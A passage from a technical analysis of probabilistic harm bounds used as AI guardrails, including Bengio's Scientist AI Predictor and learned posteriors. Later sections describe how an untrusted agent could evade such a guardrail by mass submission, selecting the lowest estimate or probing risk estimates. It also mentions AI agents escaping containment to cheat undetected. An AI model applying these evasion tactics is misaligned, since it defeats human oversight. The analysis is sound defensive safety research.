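Computing the harm bound is as hard in the worst case as computing an exact upper probability in a credal network. The proof uses E-MAJSAT, the same problem that earlier showed credal networks are hard. Suppose each theory is one setting of a formula's choice variables, all settings are equally probable, and harm occurs when the formula is true after a fair coin flip sets each chance variable. If *α* is one divided by the number of theories, every theory is in the plausible set. The harm bound is then above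 1/2 exactly when some setting of the choice variables makes the formula true for most outcomes of the coin flips.

The posterior in this example needs no computation, because a program can sample it exactly by flipping coins. Suppose there are 30 choice variables and no chance variables, and exactly one setting makes the formula true. The posterior predictive probability of harm is about one in a billion, so an estimate of zero would be almost exactly right. But the harm bound is 100%, and a sampler would need about a billion draws to find the theory that produces it. A GFlowNet trained to zero error would need just as many, because its task is to reproduce the posterior.

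Real theories may have structure that a search can use, as trees and interval MDPs do, but the plausibility test makes that structure harder to use because it applies to the theory as a whole. Suppose a theory combines a claim about a valve with a claim about a pump, and the evidence about each is independent. If the second-best claim about each part is a tenth as probable as the best, a theory with one second-best claim might pass a test at *α* = 0.05, but a theory with both has a hundredth of the best theory's posterior and fails. The choices are therefore linked, as in an MDP without rectangularity. One remedy is an outer approximation that allows every claim with at least a fraction *α* of the probability of the best alternative. The enlarged set contains every plausible theory, so its bound is valid, but it also contains theories that combine many unlikely claims and may predict far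 too much harm.

With neural networks, a common shortcut is to take the worst case over a handful of trained models. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) includes for comparison a method that uses ten networks, which may cover only a small part of what is plausible. The paper uses the same likelihood test as Hofman and colleagues, and the models that pass form a set that resembles the plausible set but has no prior. Löhr and colleagues point out that the members of an ordinary ensemble tend to cluster around the best model and miss most of the models that pass.

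Their solution is to train each network to a different level of plausibility. With five networks and *α* = 0.2, for example, one network is the best model, and the others stop training when their likelihoods reach 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the best model's. Before training, the program adds a large constant to one answer's score in each of these networks, so the network initially gives that answer a probability close to 1. In a problem with the two answers "harm" and "no harm", some networks would start with a probability of harm close to 1 and train only until they were barely plausible. This comes close to a search for a cautious theory, but such a network isn't guaranteed to be the most pessimistic plausible model, so the result is still an inner approximation.

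### The open problems

Bengio's post lists six problems to solve before the theorems can be turned into a working guardrail, and most of them involve computation. Bengio expects amortized inference to solve the problem of computing the posterior.

A guardrail has to find the cautious theory anew for each proposed action. Bengio suggests doing this by sampling at a low temperature, which means drawing theories in proportion to a high power of their score, so that the highest-scoring ones dominate. In the four-theory table, sampling in proportion to posterior times harm draws "worn" 46% of the time and "cracked" 42%. Raising the scores to the tenth power increases the share of "worn" to 74%, and raising them to the hundredth increases it to nearly 100%. Optimizers have used this technique for decades, but it doesn't guarantee finding the maximum. If the search finds a plausible theory that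 predicts too much harm, the guardrail has good grounds to reject the action, but such a theory may exist even if the search doesn't find it.

A full theory of the world may also be too large to generate for every decision. Bengio would like bounds that need only a partial explanation, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong before a risky choice. Nobody has yet derived such a bound. Another problem is keeping the guardrail from massively overestimating harm, as it did in the bandit problem when *α* was low.

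The last problem on the list is the error of the learned estimator. The theorem's protection against an agent that searches for loopholes holds only if the program computes the posterior and the maximum exactly. Neural networks are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them, and Bengio asks how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to exploit the risk estimate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies on a single learned posterior with a safety margin and leaves the measurement of its computational error to future work.

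## The Scientist AI Predictor and its margin for error

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* drops the search for a cautious theory. Its guardrail uses a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate the probability of harm, with a margin for the network's errors. This should take much less computation than searching the plausible set for every action, but it estimates average harm rather than giving a bound. As the original valve example showed, such an average can be far below the true risk even when calculated exactly. The margin doesn't correct for this, because it covers only the gap between the network and the exact posterior.

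### Probabilities of statements

The Predictor takes a context *x* and a question *y*, both written as statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. It outputs *Q*(*y* | *x*), an estimate of the exact posterior probability *P*(*y* | *x*). The exact posterior is based on a fixed dataset and on theories that are causal models of the world.

Before training, a program labels each record in the dataset either as a fact, such as a measurement, or as something that somebody said. "The technician wrote that the valve is sound" can be true even if the valve is worn. "The valve is sound" is a separate, unobserved statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence.

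The Predictor can answer in a single forward pass. It can also use a second trained model, the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that bear on the question. For the leak, the Explainer might propose "the valve is worn". After the alarm, a perfect Predictor gives this a probability of 40%, so the program treats it as true in about 40% of its samples. It then uses the Predictor to estimate the chance of a leak in each sample, which is 20% if the valve is worn and 1% if it isn't, and averages the results. The expected average is 8.6%, and with 100 samples the estimate would typically be off by about 0.9 percentage points. If each sample contained five proposed statements, the answer would take about 600 forward passes instead of one. The paper gives no running times or sample sizes.

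If all the Predictor's probabilities were exact, the average would match the direct answer, apart from sampling noise, whichever statements the Explainer proposed. So if the direct answer is 3% and the average is 8.6%, at least one of the network's probabilities is wrong, and training can penalize the inconsistency. But consistent answers can also be wrong. If the network wrongly puts "worn" at only 5%, the average falls to about 2%, which would match a direct answer of 2%.

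### Changes from the 2025 plan

In the 2025 plan, a sampler would generate theories, and the network that answers questions would learn from data simulated under them. The 2026 paper still defines the exact posterior in terms of theories, but no network has to write out a whole theory. Instead, the Explainer proposes a few relevant statements, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are. This responds to Bengio's concern about the size of full theories.

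The new paper is less specific about training and requires only a loss that is zero for the exact posterior and positive for any other distribution. GFlowNet losses can have this property, but the sampler in the pump example was inaccurate despite its low average loss.

The 2025 paper is more specific about two kinds of error. Because a sampler can miss good theories, Bengio and colleagues suggest giving it every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least scores the known ones. They also expect a bias against theories that are hard to calculate with, because a network with limited compute will tend to underestimate how well they fit the data. They consider this bias partly useful because it would lead the system to use chemistry rather than quantum physics for large molecules. But the bias could be dangerous when the system estimates harm, because the network may give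 too little weight to the only theory that predicts an explosion if that theory needs a long simulation.

Training the Predictor would probably take about as much computation as training a large language model. Bengio and colleagues want to train it from scratch because a model that has learned to imitate people may have picked up human-like goals. The 2026 paper argues that the Predictor could predict as well as an ordinary language model with the same architecture, data and compute, but doesn't test this.

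### Epistemic caution

A guardrail is most likely to let through a harmful action when the network is confident that no harm will occur and the exact posterior is not. Bengio and colleagues define epistemic caution to describe how rare such errors are. For a level *ρ* between 0 and 1, an answer fails if

*Q* < *ρ*/2 and *P* > *ρ*, or *Q* > 1 − *ρ*/2 and *P* < 1 − *ρ*.

Suppose the exact posterior probability of a leak is 8.6% and the Predictor's answer is 1%. At *ρ* = 0.05, the answer fails because it is below 2.5% while the exact posterior is above 5%. At *ρ* = 0.1, the same answer passes because the exact posterior is below 10%. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, at every level *ρ*, the share of deployment queries on which it fails shrinks to zero as training continues.

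Some harmful errors never count as failures. An answer that is too low passes at every level unless the exact probability is more than twice the answer. If the exact probability is 8.6%, an answer of 5% therefore passes, although it would make a guardrail with a 6% threshold wrongly allow the action.

The paper derives epistemic caution in one step from its Assumption 4.13. The assumption is that, as the amount of training *t* grows, a margin *δ*ₜ can shrink to zero while the share of deployment queries with an error |*Q* − *P*| greater than *δ*ₜ also shrinks to zero. Every failure at level *ρ* is an error of more than *ρ*/2, so once *δ*ₜ is below *ρ*/2, all the failures are among the queries with errors greater than *δ*ₜ, whose share shrinks to zero.

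The proof is correct, but it assumes that training converges, which is the difficult part. A loss with a single minimum defines the right target but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. The assumption also doesn't include a rate of convergence, so an engineer can't use it to predict how accurate the Predictor will be after a given amount of training. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries.

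### Margins and abstention

One objection to this approach is that nobody can compute the exact posterior and a network may be far from it. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computation. Short of that limit, they would rely on the Explainer to reduce errors, on conservative margins, and on abstention when uncertainty is large.

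If the Predictor's error is at most three percentage points and the limit on the probability of harm is 10%, the guardrail applies a three-point margin and approves only actions whose estimated probability of harm is below 7%. If the error exceeds three points on a small share *β* of queries, the margin still works for the rest.

The guardrail in the paper uses log-odds instead of a fixed limit. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of its odds, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The guardrail compares the Predictor's probabilities of harm with and without an action, and blocks the action if it raises the log-odds by *α* or more. Suppose the probability of a leak is 1% if a valve stays shut and 8.6% if it opens. The log-odds rise by 2.2, so a guardrail with *α* = 1 blocks opening the valve. If the Predictor outputs 2% instead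 of 8.6%, the log-odds rise by only 0.7 and the guardrail allows it.

When harm is rare, a small error in its predicted probability can cause a large error in the log-odds. If an action raises the chance of an explosion from one in a million to one in 10,000, the log-odds rise by 4.6. But a Predictor that is accurate to within 0.1 percentage points could report one in a million both times, and the guardrail would detect no increase. For rare harms, the error has to be small relative to the probability, and neither Assumption 4.13 nor the paper's margin guarantees this after any finite amount of training.

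Abstention also needs a safe default. Keeping an ordinary valve shut may be harmless, but keeping a pressure-relief valve shut could cause an explosion. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

The paper leaves the size of the margin to future work. But it offers one way for the Predictor to express what the 2025 paper calls computational uncertainty, which more computation could reduce without new data. For example, the statement "the exact posterior probability of a leak is below 10%" is either true or false once the prior and the data are fixed. If the Predictor gives this statement a probability of only 70%, the guardrail could abstain. However, the same network produces both the estimate and the assessment of its error, so a theory it has never found could be missing from both.

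LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build Scientist AI, has not published a measurement that would settle the matter. Its announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), proposes experiments but reports no results. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no working Predictor or measurements of its calibration, but it also omitted the July paper, so the list may be incomplete. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

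*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that the Scientist AI method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that even a successful system would have the same kinds of alignment failures as an AI agent. The practical objection is hard to test without a working Predictor.

### The chance of training a dangerous Predictor

The paper's main theorem addresses a different worry, which is that training might accidentally produce a Predictor that steers events toward harm. In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that predictors with goals of their own make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors. The theorem turns this idea into an inequality:

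probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that event, over the whole deployment, by more than a chosen limit compared with a system that withholds every answer.

The proof sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands with similar training loss. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's parameters are still random. Training can multiply the dangerous share within a band by at most *C*_bad. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band at the start, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. This limit holds in every band, so it holds for the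 average across them.

Bengio and colleagues give informal reasons to expect both *R*_shell and *C*_bad to be small. *R*_shell should be small because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In their example, a chatbot can gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if a guardrail misjudges 100 replies to each of them. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. *C*_bad should be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, and so provides no direct signal that favors the dangerous Predictors.

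Neither number can be computed directly in practice. Drawing random networks doesn't help much, because almost none of them have a low loss. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none would be only weak evidence for it.

The theorem limits the probability that a training run produces a Predictor with a dangerous overall effect, as measured using the exact posterior, not the true theory. It doesn't guarantee that its harm estimate for any particular action is high enough. A Predictor that isn't dangerous in this sense can still report a 1% chance of a leak when the posterior gives 8.6%. The 2024 bounds, by contrast, apply to each action and to the true probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or compute.

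Small permitted risks can add up, as in the bandit problem, so even the exact posterior might not make the whole deployment safe. If each of 50 actions raises the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1 and the effects add together, a 0.1% probability of harm becomes about 13%. The paper therefore requires designers to check or assume separately that the exact posterior's guardrail is safe over a full deployment.

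### Errors that line up without a hidden goal

An appendix supports the sparsity argument with geometry, treating a Predictor's errors as a vector with one component per query. Suppose there are a million queries, harm depends on 10,000 of them, and a Predictor is dangerous if those 10,000 account for at least 2% of its total squared error, twice their average share. If all directions are equally likely, at most one Predictor in about 10⁶⁷⁷ is dangerous. The paper's formula would give one in 10⁸⁵⁰ because it mistakenly swaps the two distributions in a KL divergence, but the share is negligible either way.

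The result is very different if harm depends on a single query. Suppose a Predictor is dangerous when its squared error on that query is at least ten times the average. About 0.16% of Predictors would then be dangerous. The sparsity argument therefore gives little reassurance about an action that can cause a disaster if it is mistakenly approved once.

Real networks also don't make errors in random directions, because the same parameters produce every answer. A Predictor that doesn't recognize gradual manipulation as harmful could misjudge all 10,000 of the chatbot's replies. The probability of disaster would then be close to the probability that the Predictor has this flaw, which might be 1% rather than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Mode dropping has a similar effect. The faulty sampler in the pump example underestimates the risk of every action that raises the pump speed, although nothing in its training favored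 leaks.

An honest mistake can therefore be coordinated, in which case the theorem still applies to the Predictor but *R*_shell may no longer be small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsity can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions shared by many networks with similar losses. They expect errors to show up as higher loss or greater uncertainty, and they require training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm. But an error on questions that training rarely samples can leave the average loss almost unchanged, as in the pump example.

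### When an untrusted agent proposes the actions

The paper answers the safety side of the intractability objection by arguing that limited computation may make the Predictor inaccurate but does not bias training toward harm. If the remaining errors are scattered, a harmful plan that needs many mistaken approvals should fail. This argument is reasonable when the people or programs querying the Predictor have no incentive to find its errors.

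An untrusted agent may have such an interest. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection. Such an agent could supply the coordination that the Predictor's errors lack. In the chatbot example, a chatbot that can propose many replies at each turn needs the guardrail to misjudge only one.

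The inequality still holds in this case, because the definition of a dangerous Predictor depends on what would happen in the deployment, including what the agent would do. But a Predictor with ordinary, scattered errors could now count as dangerous. If most Predictors in some band have errors that the agent can exploit, *R*_shell is close to 1 and the theorem gives no useful limit. Bengio and colleagues place adversarial queries and the safety of agentic systems built on the Predictor outside the paper's scope.

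The agent also affects the accuracy argument, because Assumption 4.13 is about the queries that arise in deployment, which the agent helps choose. Suppose the Predictor's error exceeds the margin on 1% of an agent's proposals. If most proposals are dangerous and the guardrail approves only 2% of all proposals, up to half of the approved actions could be misjudged. Uncoordinated errors matter less than coordinated ones only if the harm requires many mistaken approvals and the source of the proposals isn't selecting for errors.

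As a defense, the 2025 paper proposes either using more computation on suspicious queries to generate explanations and simulated cases that reduce the uncertainty an attacker is exploiting, or rejecting those queries. In the 2026 design, the Predictor receives an agent's statement that its plan is safe only as a record that the agent said so. This should make the guardrail less vulnerable to false claims or hidden instructions, but it doesn't help if the agent describes its plan accurately and the Predictor underestimates the harm.

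## Whether a harm bound survives approximate computation

The seven cases do their computation at different times and make different kinds of error:

| Case | Cost before deployment | Cost per query | What drives the cost | Direction of error | Is the error known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact credal networks | Building the model | 0.04 seconds to six hours in tests, and sometimes no answer after 12 hours | Combinations of corners; treewidth | None | Yes, it is zero |
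| Approximate credal bounds | Building the model | Similar for the merging method; much less for local searches | Length of the lists; number of variables | Too low for inner methods, too high for outer ones, either for loopy messages | Only for the merging method |
| Interval MDPs | 30 seconds to two hours for 43,000 states | One sort of the next states | Transitions, which multiply with each variable | Too low if the solver stops early, too high if it works down from 1 | Yes, if the solver computes both sequences |
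| GFlowNets for causal graphs | Training, repeated when data arrive | Up to 46 steps per sampled graph with ten variables | How well training covers the graphs | Either | No |
| Learned posteriors in physics | Five to seven days of training | One second to ten hours | Simulating signals for the weights | Either | Estimated, except for regions the network misses |
| Bandit guardrail | None | About 10,000 harm probabilities per step | Number of theories | None in the arithmetic | Yes, it is zero |
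| Scientist AI Predictor | Similar to training a large language model | One forward pass, or several hundred | Size of the network and its training | Either | No |

The running times come from different problems and machines, so they show where each method spends its computation but can't be used to rank the methods. An interval MDP, like an amortized network, needs one long calculation that serves every later query, while a credal network needs a new calculation for each query. In tests by Mauá and colleagues, credal networks with ten four-valued variables took a median of 248 seconds per query. At that speed, a guardrail that checked 1,000 actions a day would need three computers running around the clock.

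### When training pays for itself

Suppose training costs *T*, the slow method costs *s* per query, and the trained network costs *a* per query. The network saves computation after

*N* = *T* / (*s* − *a*)

queries. For the neutron-star network, *T* is about six days, *s* is two hours and *a* is one second, which gives the 72 analyses mentioned earlier. The comparison depends on the rival. Against the hybrid methods that need 21 to 33 minutes, the break-even point is between 262 and 412 queries.

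The time spent checking the network counts toward *a*. If a guardrail falls back on the two-hour method for 5% of its queries, *a* rises to about six minutes and *N* to 76. If it falls back for half of them, *N* is about 144. Retraining matters more, because a GFlowNet trained on one dataset has to make up its training time before the next data arrive.

In the bandit problem, the exact calculation is so small that training a network would probably never save computation. For causal graphs with ten variables, listing every graph would take 130 years, so training a network saves computation from the first query, but nobody has an exact answer to compare with the network's.

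### Error in a credal bound

Let *p* be the true probability of harm and *U* the exact upper probability. If the credal set contains the true distribution, *p* is at most *U*. An algorithm with a declared relative error *ε* returns a number *A* that is at least *U*/(1 + *ε*). Therefore

(1 + *ε*)*A* ≥ *U* ≥ *p*,

and the inflated number is a valid harm bound. With *ε* = 0.1 and *A* = 4.8%, it is 5.28%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold should block an action that the raw number would let through. The merging algorithm never returns more than *U*, so inflation costs at most a factor of 1 + *ε*. If an algorithm declares an absolute error instead, the guardrail adds it. A local search declares neither, which leaves nothing to inflate by.

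Engineers can treat doubts about the set in the same way. If the true distribution lies outside the set but within total variation distance *d* of some member, *U* + *d* is a valid bound, because no event's probability differs by more than *d* between the two distributions. The value of *d* has to come from knowledge of the plant, since no algorithm can supply it.

### Error in an average

Write *w*ᵢ for the exact posterior of theory *i*, *q*ᵢ for the learned posterior and *h*ᵢ for the theory's probability of harm. The error in the posterior predictive is Σ (*w*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)*h*ᵢ. The positive differences add up to the total variation distance *d*, and the negative ones to −*d*. The sum is largest when the network understates the theories that predict the most harm and overstates those that predict the least, so the error is at most

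*d* × (*h*_max − *h*_min) ≤ *d*.

In the original valve example, *d* was 0.30 and the two theories gave leak probabilities of 20% and 1%. Multiplying *d* by the difference between those probabilities gives 0.057, which equals the gap between the faulty program's answer and the correct one.

Adding *d* to the learned average therefore gives a valid upper limit on the exact average. The exact average can still be far below the true risk. Turning it into a harm bound takes another step, which uses the true theory's posterior *w*\* and probability of harm *h*\*. The average includes the term *w*\**h*\* and no negative terms, so *h*\* is at most the average divided by *w*\*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, *w*\* never falls below *δ* times the true theory's prior. If *Q* is the learned average, this gives

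*h*\* ≤ (*Q* + *d*) / (*δ* × prior).

This bound doesn't require a search for a cautious theory, so it would suit a system such as the Predictor that outputs only averages, but it is very loose. With a prior of 10% and *δ* = 5%, the divisor is 0.005. To certify a risk below 10%, *Q* + *d* would have to be below 0.0005, and a distance of 0.02 alone makes the bound at least 400%.

### How a maximum collapses

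Suppose the exact posterior assigns two theories 98% and 2%, and a network has learned to assign them 100% and 0%. The harm probabilities under the two theories are 1% and 90%, and *α* is 0.01. With the exact posterior, the second theory makes up 2% of the running total, which is above *α*, so it belongs to the plausible set and the harm bound is 90%. With the learned posterior, that theory drops out of the set and the bound is 1%.

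The total variation distance is only 0.02, and the posterior predictive probability of harm falls by 1.8 percentage points, from 2.8% to 1%. But if the second theory is true, the guardrail approves an action that will probably cause harm.

A small enough distance would prevent this. The learned posterior of the true theory is at least *w*\* − *d*, so the theory stays in the set if *α* is at most *δ* × prior − *d*. With a prior of 10% and *δ* = 5%, *d* has to be below 0.5%. If *d* is 0.3%, *α* can be as high as 0.2%. For a theory with a 100-bit description, *d* would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³², which no training run could achieve or verify.

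### A repair that uses ratios

The requirement is easier to meet if it limits the ratio between the true theory's exact and learned weights. Suppose the learned posterior never understates the true theory's weight by more than a factor of *c*, so that *q*\* ≥ *w*\*/*c* after every update. The earlier proof still applies, but with a lower floor. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, *q*\* never falls below *δ* × prior/*c*, so the true theory stays in the set and the bound is valid if *α* < *δ* × prior/*c*.

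With a prior of 10%, *δ* = 5% and *c* = 2, *α* must be below 0.0025 instead of 0.005. The set can then have about 400 members instead of 200, and the bound may be looser. If the condition on *c* fails with probability *β*, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − *δ* − *β*.

The bound weakens only if the network gives the true theory too little probability. The network can give it too much, or misjudge the false theories in any way that leaves *q*\* high enough. In the two-theory example, *c* is infinite because the network gave the second theory zero probability, so no *α* helps. If the network had given that theory 1%, *c* would be 2, and halving *α* would have made up for the error.

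The repair still leaves the program to search for the worst theory in the learned set.

### Why a training loss doesn't certify *c*

The engineers don't know which theory is true, so they need a limit on *w*/*q* for every theory that might be true. Training minimizes an average loss, which can be small even when *w*/*q* is very large for one theory. The faulty sampler in the pump example had an average loss of 0.0002 but understated the probability of one graph by a factor of 600,000.

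Several theorems relate a GFlowNet's loss to its distribution. *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* proves that the KL divergence between the sampler and its target is at most the quantity that trajectory balance minimizes. Deleu uses the related fact that the divergence between two distributions over finished graphs is at most the divergence between the corresponding distributions over whole trajectories. The theorem by Hu and colleagues also accounts for coverage.

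A limit on the forward KL divergence does limit *c*, but only weakly. If the network understates a theory with posterior *w* by a factor *c*, the divergence is at least *w*(ln *c* − 1). A certified divergence of at most *κ* therefore gives

*c* ≤ exp(1 + *κ*/*w*).

Hu and colleagues' theorem gave a *κ* of 0.04 for an average loss of 0.0002 with good coverage. For a theory whose posterior is 0.005, *c* could then be as high as 8,100. Lowering *κ* to 0.005 brings the limit down to 7.4. To keep *c* that low, the divergence has to be about as small as the posterior of the theory the engineers are afraid of losing.

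A training run that has stopped improving isn't good evidence that the network has learned the correct policy either. Some of the error comes from the network's limited ability to represent that policy. This error doesn't appear in the gradient, so training can stop while it remains. Hu and colleagues show that it vanishes for a model that stores a separate number for every state, but a neural network shares its parameters among states. They acknowledge that coverage and their other conditions still need to be checked for neural networks.

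Lei and colleagues start from a limit on the error of every trajectory. This would also limit *c*, but there are too many trajectories to check.

Some flaws in a sampler matter much less than others. da Silva and colleagues analyze a GFlowNet that is correct except that it sends too much probability down one branch. If the excess is 5% of the total flow, every object outside the branch becomes less likely by a factor of 1.05, so *c* is at most 1.05. If the sampler instead sends too little probability down a branch, *c* has no such limit. An engineer who must choose between the two errors should therefore prefer a sampler that uses some of its draws on poor theories.

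### Errors in each theory's probability of harm

So far, the program has used the exact harm that each theory predicts. If it instead uses estimates that are off by at most *η*, the posterior predictive is off by at most *d* + *η*, and adding *η* to the plausible-set bound makes it valid again.

For the plausible set, only the true theory's estimate has to be accurate, because the largest estimate in the set is at least that estimate, which is at least *h*\* − *η*. Overestimating the other theories' risks can loosen the bound, but no error in their estimates can invalidate it. If the program estimates each theory's risk from *n* independent simulation runs, the probability that the true theory's estimate is more than *η* too low is at most exp(−2*nη*²), by Hoeffding's inequality. With *η* = 0.01, about 35,000 runs per theory reduce that probability to 0.1%, regardless of the set's size. The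 total computation still grows with the set, since the program has to simulate every member.

The number of actions affects the accuracy. Keeping the probability of any failure over 1,000 actions at 0.1% takes about 69,000 simulator runs per action for each theory. If the estimates come from a neural network instead of a simulator, Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply, and *η* is as hard to certify as *c*.

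Small errors also add up over a deployment. The probability that at least one action causes harm is at most the sum of the actions' harm bounds. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the Predictor's outputs in a similar way, using log-odds. In probabilities, a 10% budget split equally over 25 actions allows 0.4% for each. If every bound is too low by 0.1 percentage points, the total risk can reach 12.5%.

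### An agent that searches for errors

Suppose a guardrail mistakenly approves 0.1% of harmful proposals. If an agent submits *n* independent harmful proposals, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 proposals and 95% for 3,000. At an error rate of one in a million, reaching 95% takes about three million proposals, which may not be many for a program.

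A safety margin has the same problem. Suppose the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the guardrail enforces a 10% limit by allowing only plans with estimates below 7%. For a plan whose true risk is just over 10%, the three-point margin fails about 0.13% of the time. But if the agent has 1,000 such plans with independent errors and submits the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 6.8%, so the guardrail will usually allow the plan.

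These figures assume that the agent searches blindly. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves a plan only if the plan has ten particular yes-or-no features, each of which lowers the estimated risk a little. About one random plan in 1,000 has all ten. An agent that can see the estimate and change one feature at a time can find such a plan in at most 11 queries. A guardrail should therefore return only yes or no, not the estimate. It can also stop an agent after a few rejections. With ten attempts and a 0.1% error rate, the probability of a mistaken approval is about 1%, provided that the agent can't practice on a copy of the guardrail.

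An agent's search over actions can weaken some parts of a harm bound but not others. The plausible-set theorem by Bengio and colleagues and a limit on *c* each cover all actions at once, so if either holds, the agent can't find an action for which it fails. Errors in the harm probabilities vary from action to action, so an agent can look for the action with the worst error. To withstand search, the bound *η* on these errors has to hold for every action the agent could propose.

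An exact credal bound has no calculation error for the agent to find, but the agent can still look for actions that the model describes badly. If the model leaves out corrosion, the plan that scores best under the model may corrode the pipes.

The Predictor paper suggests using a separate estimator of the Predictor's error to make the guardrail stricter where the error is large. That would help against known weaknesses, but the agent could search for cases where both the Predictor and the error estimator are wrong.

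### Approximations that come with an error limit

Some methods can compute a limit on their own error along with the answer because the problems they solve have a lot of structure. *Data-informed posterior approximation for Bayesian linear inverse problems* (2026) deals with data that depend linearly on the unknown quantities. It builds an approximate posterior in steps and updates two limits on the error with almost no extra computation. These limits can be more reliable than calculating the error directly, which can run into numerical problems.

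*Error bounds for approximate posteriors from likelihood-informed reduced-order models* (2026) proves that when a simplified model replaces a slower one, the errors in the posterior's mean and covariance are at most constant multiples of the error in the simplified model. In the plant, a fast model of the pipes could then replace a slow one if the relationship between pressure and the sensor readings is close to linear.

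If the KL divergence is at most *κ*, the total variation distance is at most √(*κ*/2). A certified *κ* of 0.0002 means a distance of at most 0.01, so a guardrail could add one percentage point to the learned average.

Certified bounds also exist for probabilistic programs, which make random choices and condition on observations. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) computes such bounds. It also describes an earlier case in which guaranteed bounds revealed that the inference tool Pyro had given wrong results for a program with a loop.

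The certificates guarantee less when there is less structure. *Adaptive mixture variational inference for spike-and-slab regression* (2026) shows how a program can verify that a new approximation is better than the old one. If the computed loss is 5.0 for the old one and 4.7 for the new one, and neither figure is off by more than 0.1, the new one is certainly better. This comparison doesn't show how far the new approximation is from the best possible one. According to the paper, neither local convergence nor a finite number of validation checks can certify that distance.

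Repeated updating makes certification harder still. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) studies systems that approximate a new posterior each time data arrive. It proves that the total error stays bounded if the error of each update does. However, users usually can't compute one of its two sets of limits because it contains an intractable probability.

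*Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) analyzes a sampler that updates blocks of parameters in turn and uses a network for some of the blocks. If *D* is the network's KL error averaged over the exact posterior, a sampler that starts from that posterior gives probabilities off by at most √(*tD*/2) after *t* rounds. With *D* = 0.0002, the limit is 0.1 after 100 rounds and reaches 1 after 10,000. Training measures the average error over simulated cases, which may be much smaller than *D* for the case at hand. The paper also gives an example in which faulty updates make it hard for the sampler to leave a region the network learned badly, so it spends most of its time there.

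### Learned search with a checked bound

A network can save computation by proposing theories for a conventional program to score exactly. The program also allows for any theories the network may have missed, so no one has to trust the network's probabilities.

For the posterior predictive, let *S* be the total score of the listed theories, where each score is the prior times the probability of the data. Let *A* be the same total with each score multiplied by the theory's probability of harm. The unlisted theories have a combined prior *r*, and suppose that none of them gives the data a probability above *L*. Their combined score is then at most *rL*. In the worst case they all predict certain harm, so the exact average is at most

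(*A* + *rL*) / (*S* + *rL*).

In the pump example, the faulty sampler finds only the graphs "no arrow" and "pressure → speed". These graphs score 0.04 and 0.12, and each gives a 1% chance of a leak, so *S* is 0.16 and *A* is 0.0016. The missing graph has a prior of 0.40. If the engineers know only that *L* is at most 1, the limit is 72%. This is far above the exact 12.4%, but it is valid, and it shows the gap that the training loss did not. Once the network proposes the missing graph, *r* is zero and the limit equals the exact average.

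With ten variables, a list of a thousand graphs leaves out nearly all of the prior probability, so a single ceiling for all the other graphs would give a limit close to 100%. The program has to rule out graphs in large groups, for instance by proving that every graph without a certain arrow fits the data badly.

The same approach works for the plausible set. Suppose no theory in some group scores above *u*, and the listed theories that score more than *u* have a combined score of *S*ᵤ. If *u* < *αS*ᵤ, no theory in the group can pass the plausibility test. In the table of four valve theories, suppose the network has listed "sound" and "worn", with a total score of 0.90, and *α* is 0.05. The program could rule out all the other theories if it proved that none scores above 0.04, because 0.04 is less than 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. It can't prove this, because "cracked" scores 0.09, so the search has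 to go on. The program can also dismiss a group by proving that none of its theories predicts more harm than the current bound.

In this design, a bad network wastes time or leaves the bound too loose, but it doesn't make the bound too low. Proof certificates for interval MDPs offer the same protection. Good ceilings are hard to find. In the worst case, there may be no short proof that the remaining theories are harmless, so the program has to report a high bound or check the theories one by one. The approach is therefore most promising for models whose structure lets a program dismiss many theories at once.

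Importance weighting is a weaker kind of check, because it doesn't account for theories that the network never proposes.

### A certified crude model or an uncertified rich one

The gap between the true risk and the risk a guardrail computes combines model error and calculation error, and a certificate covers only the calculation error.

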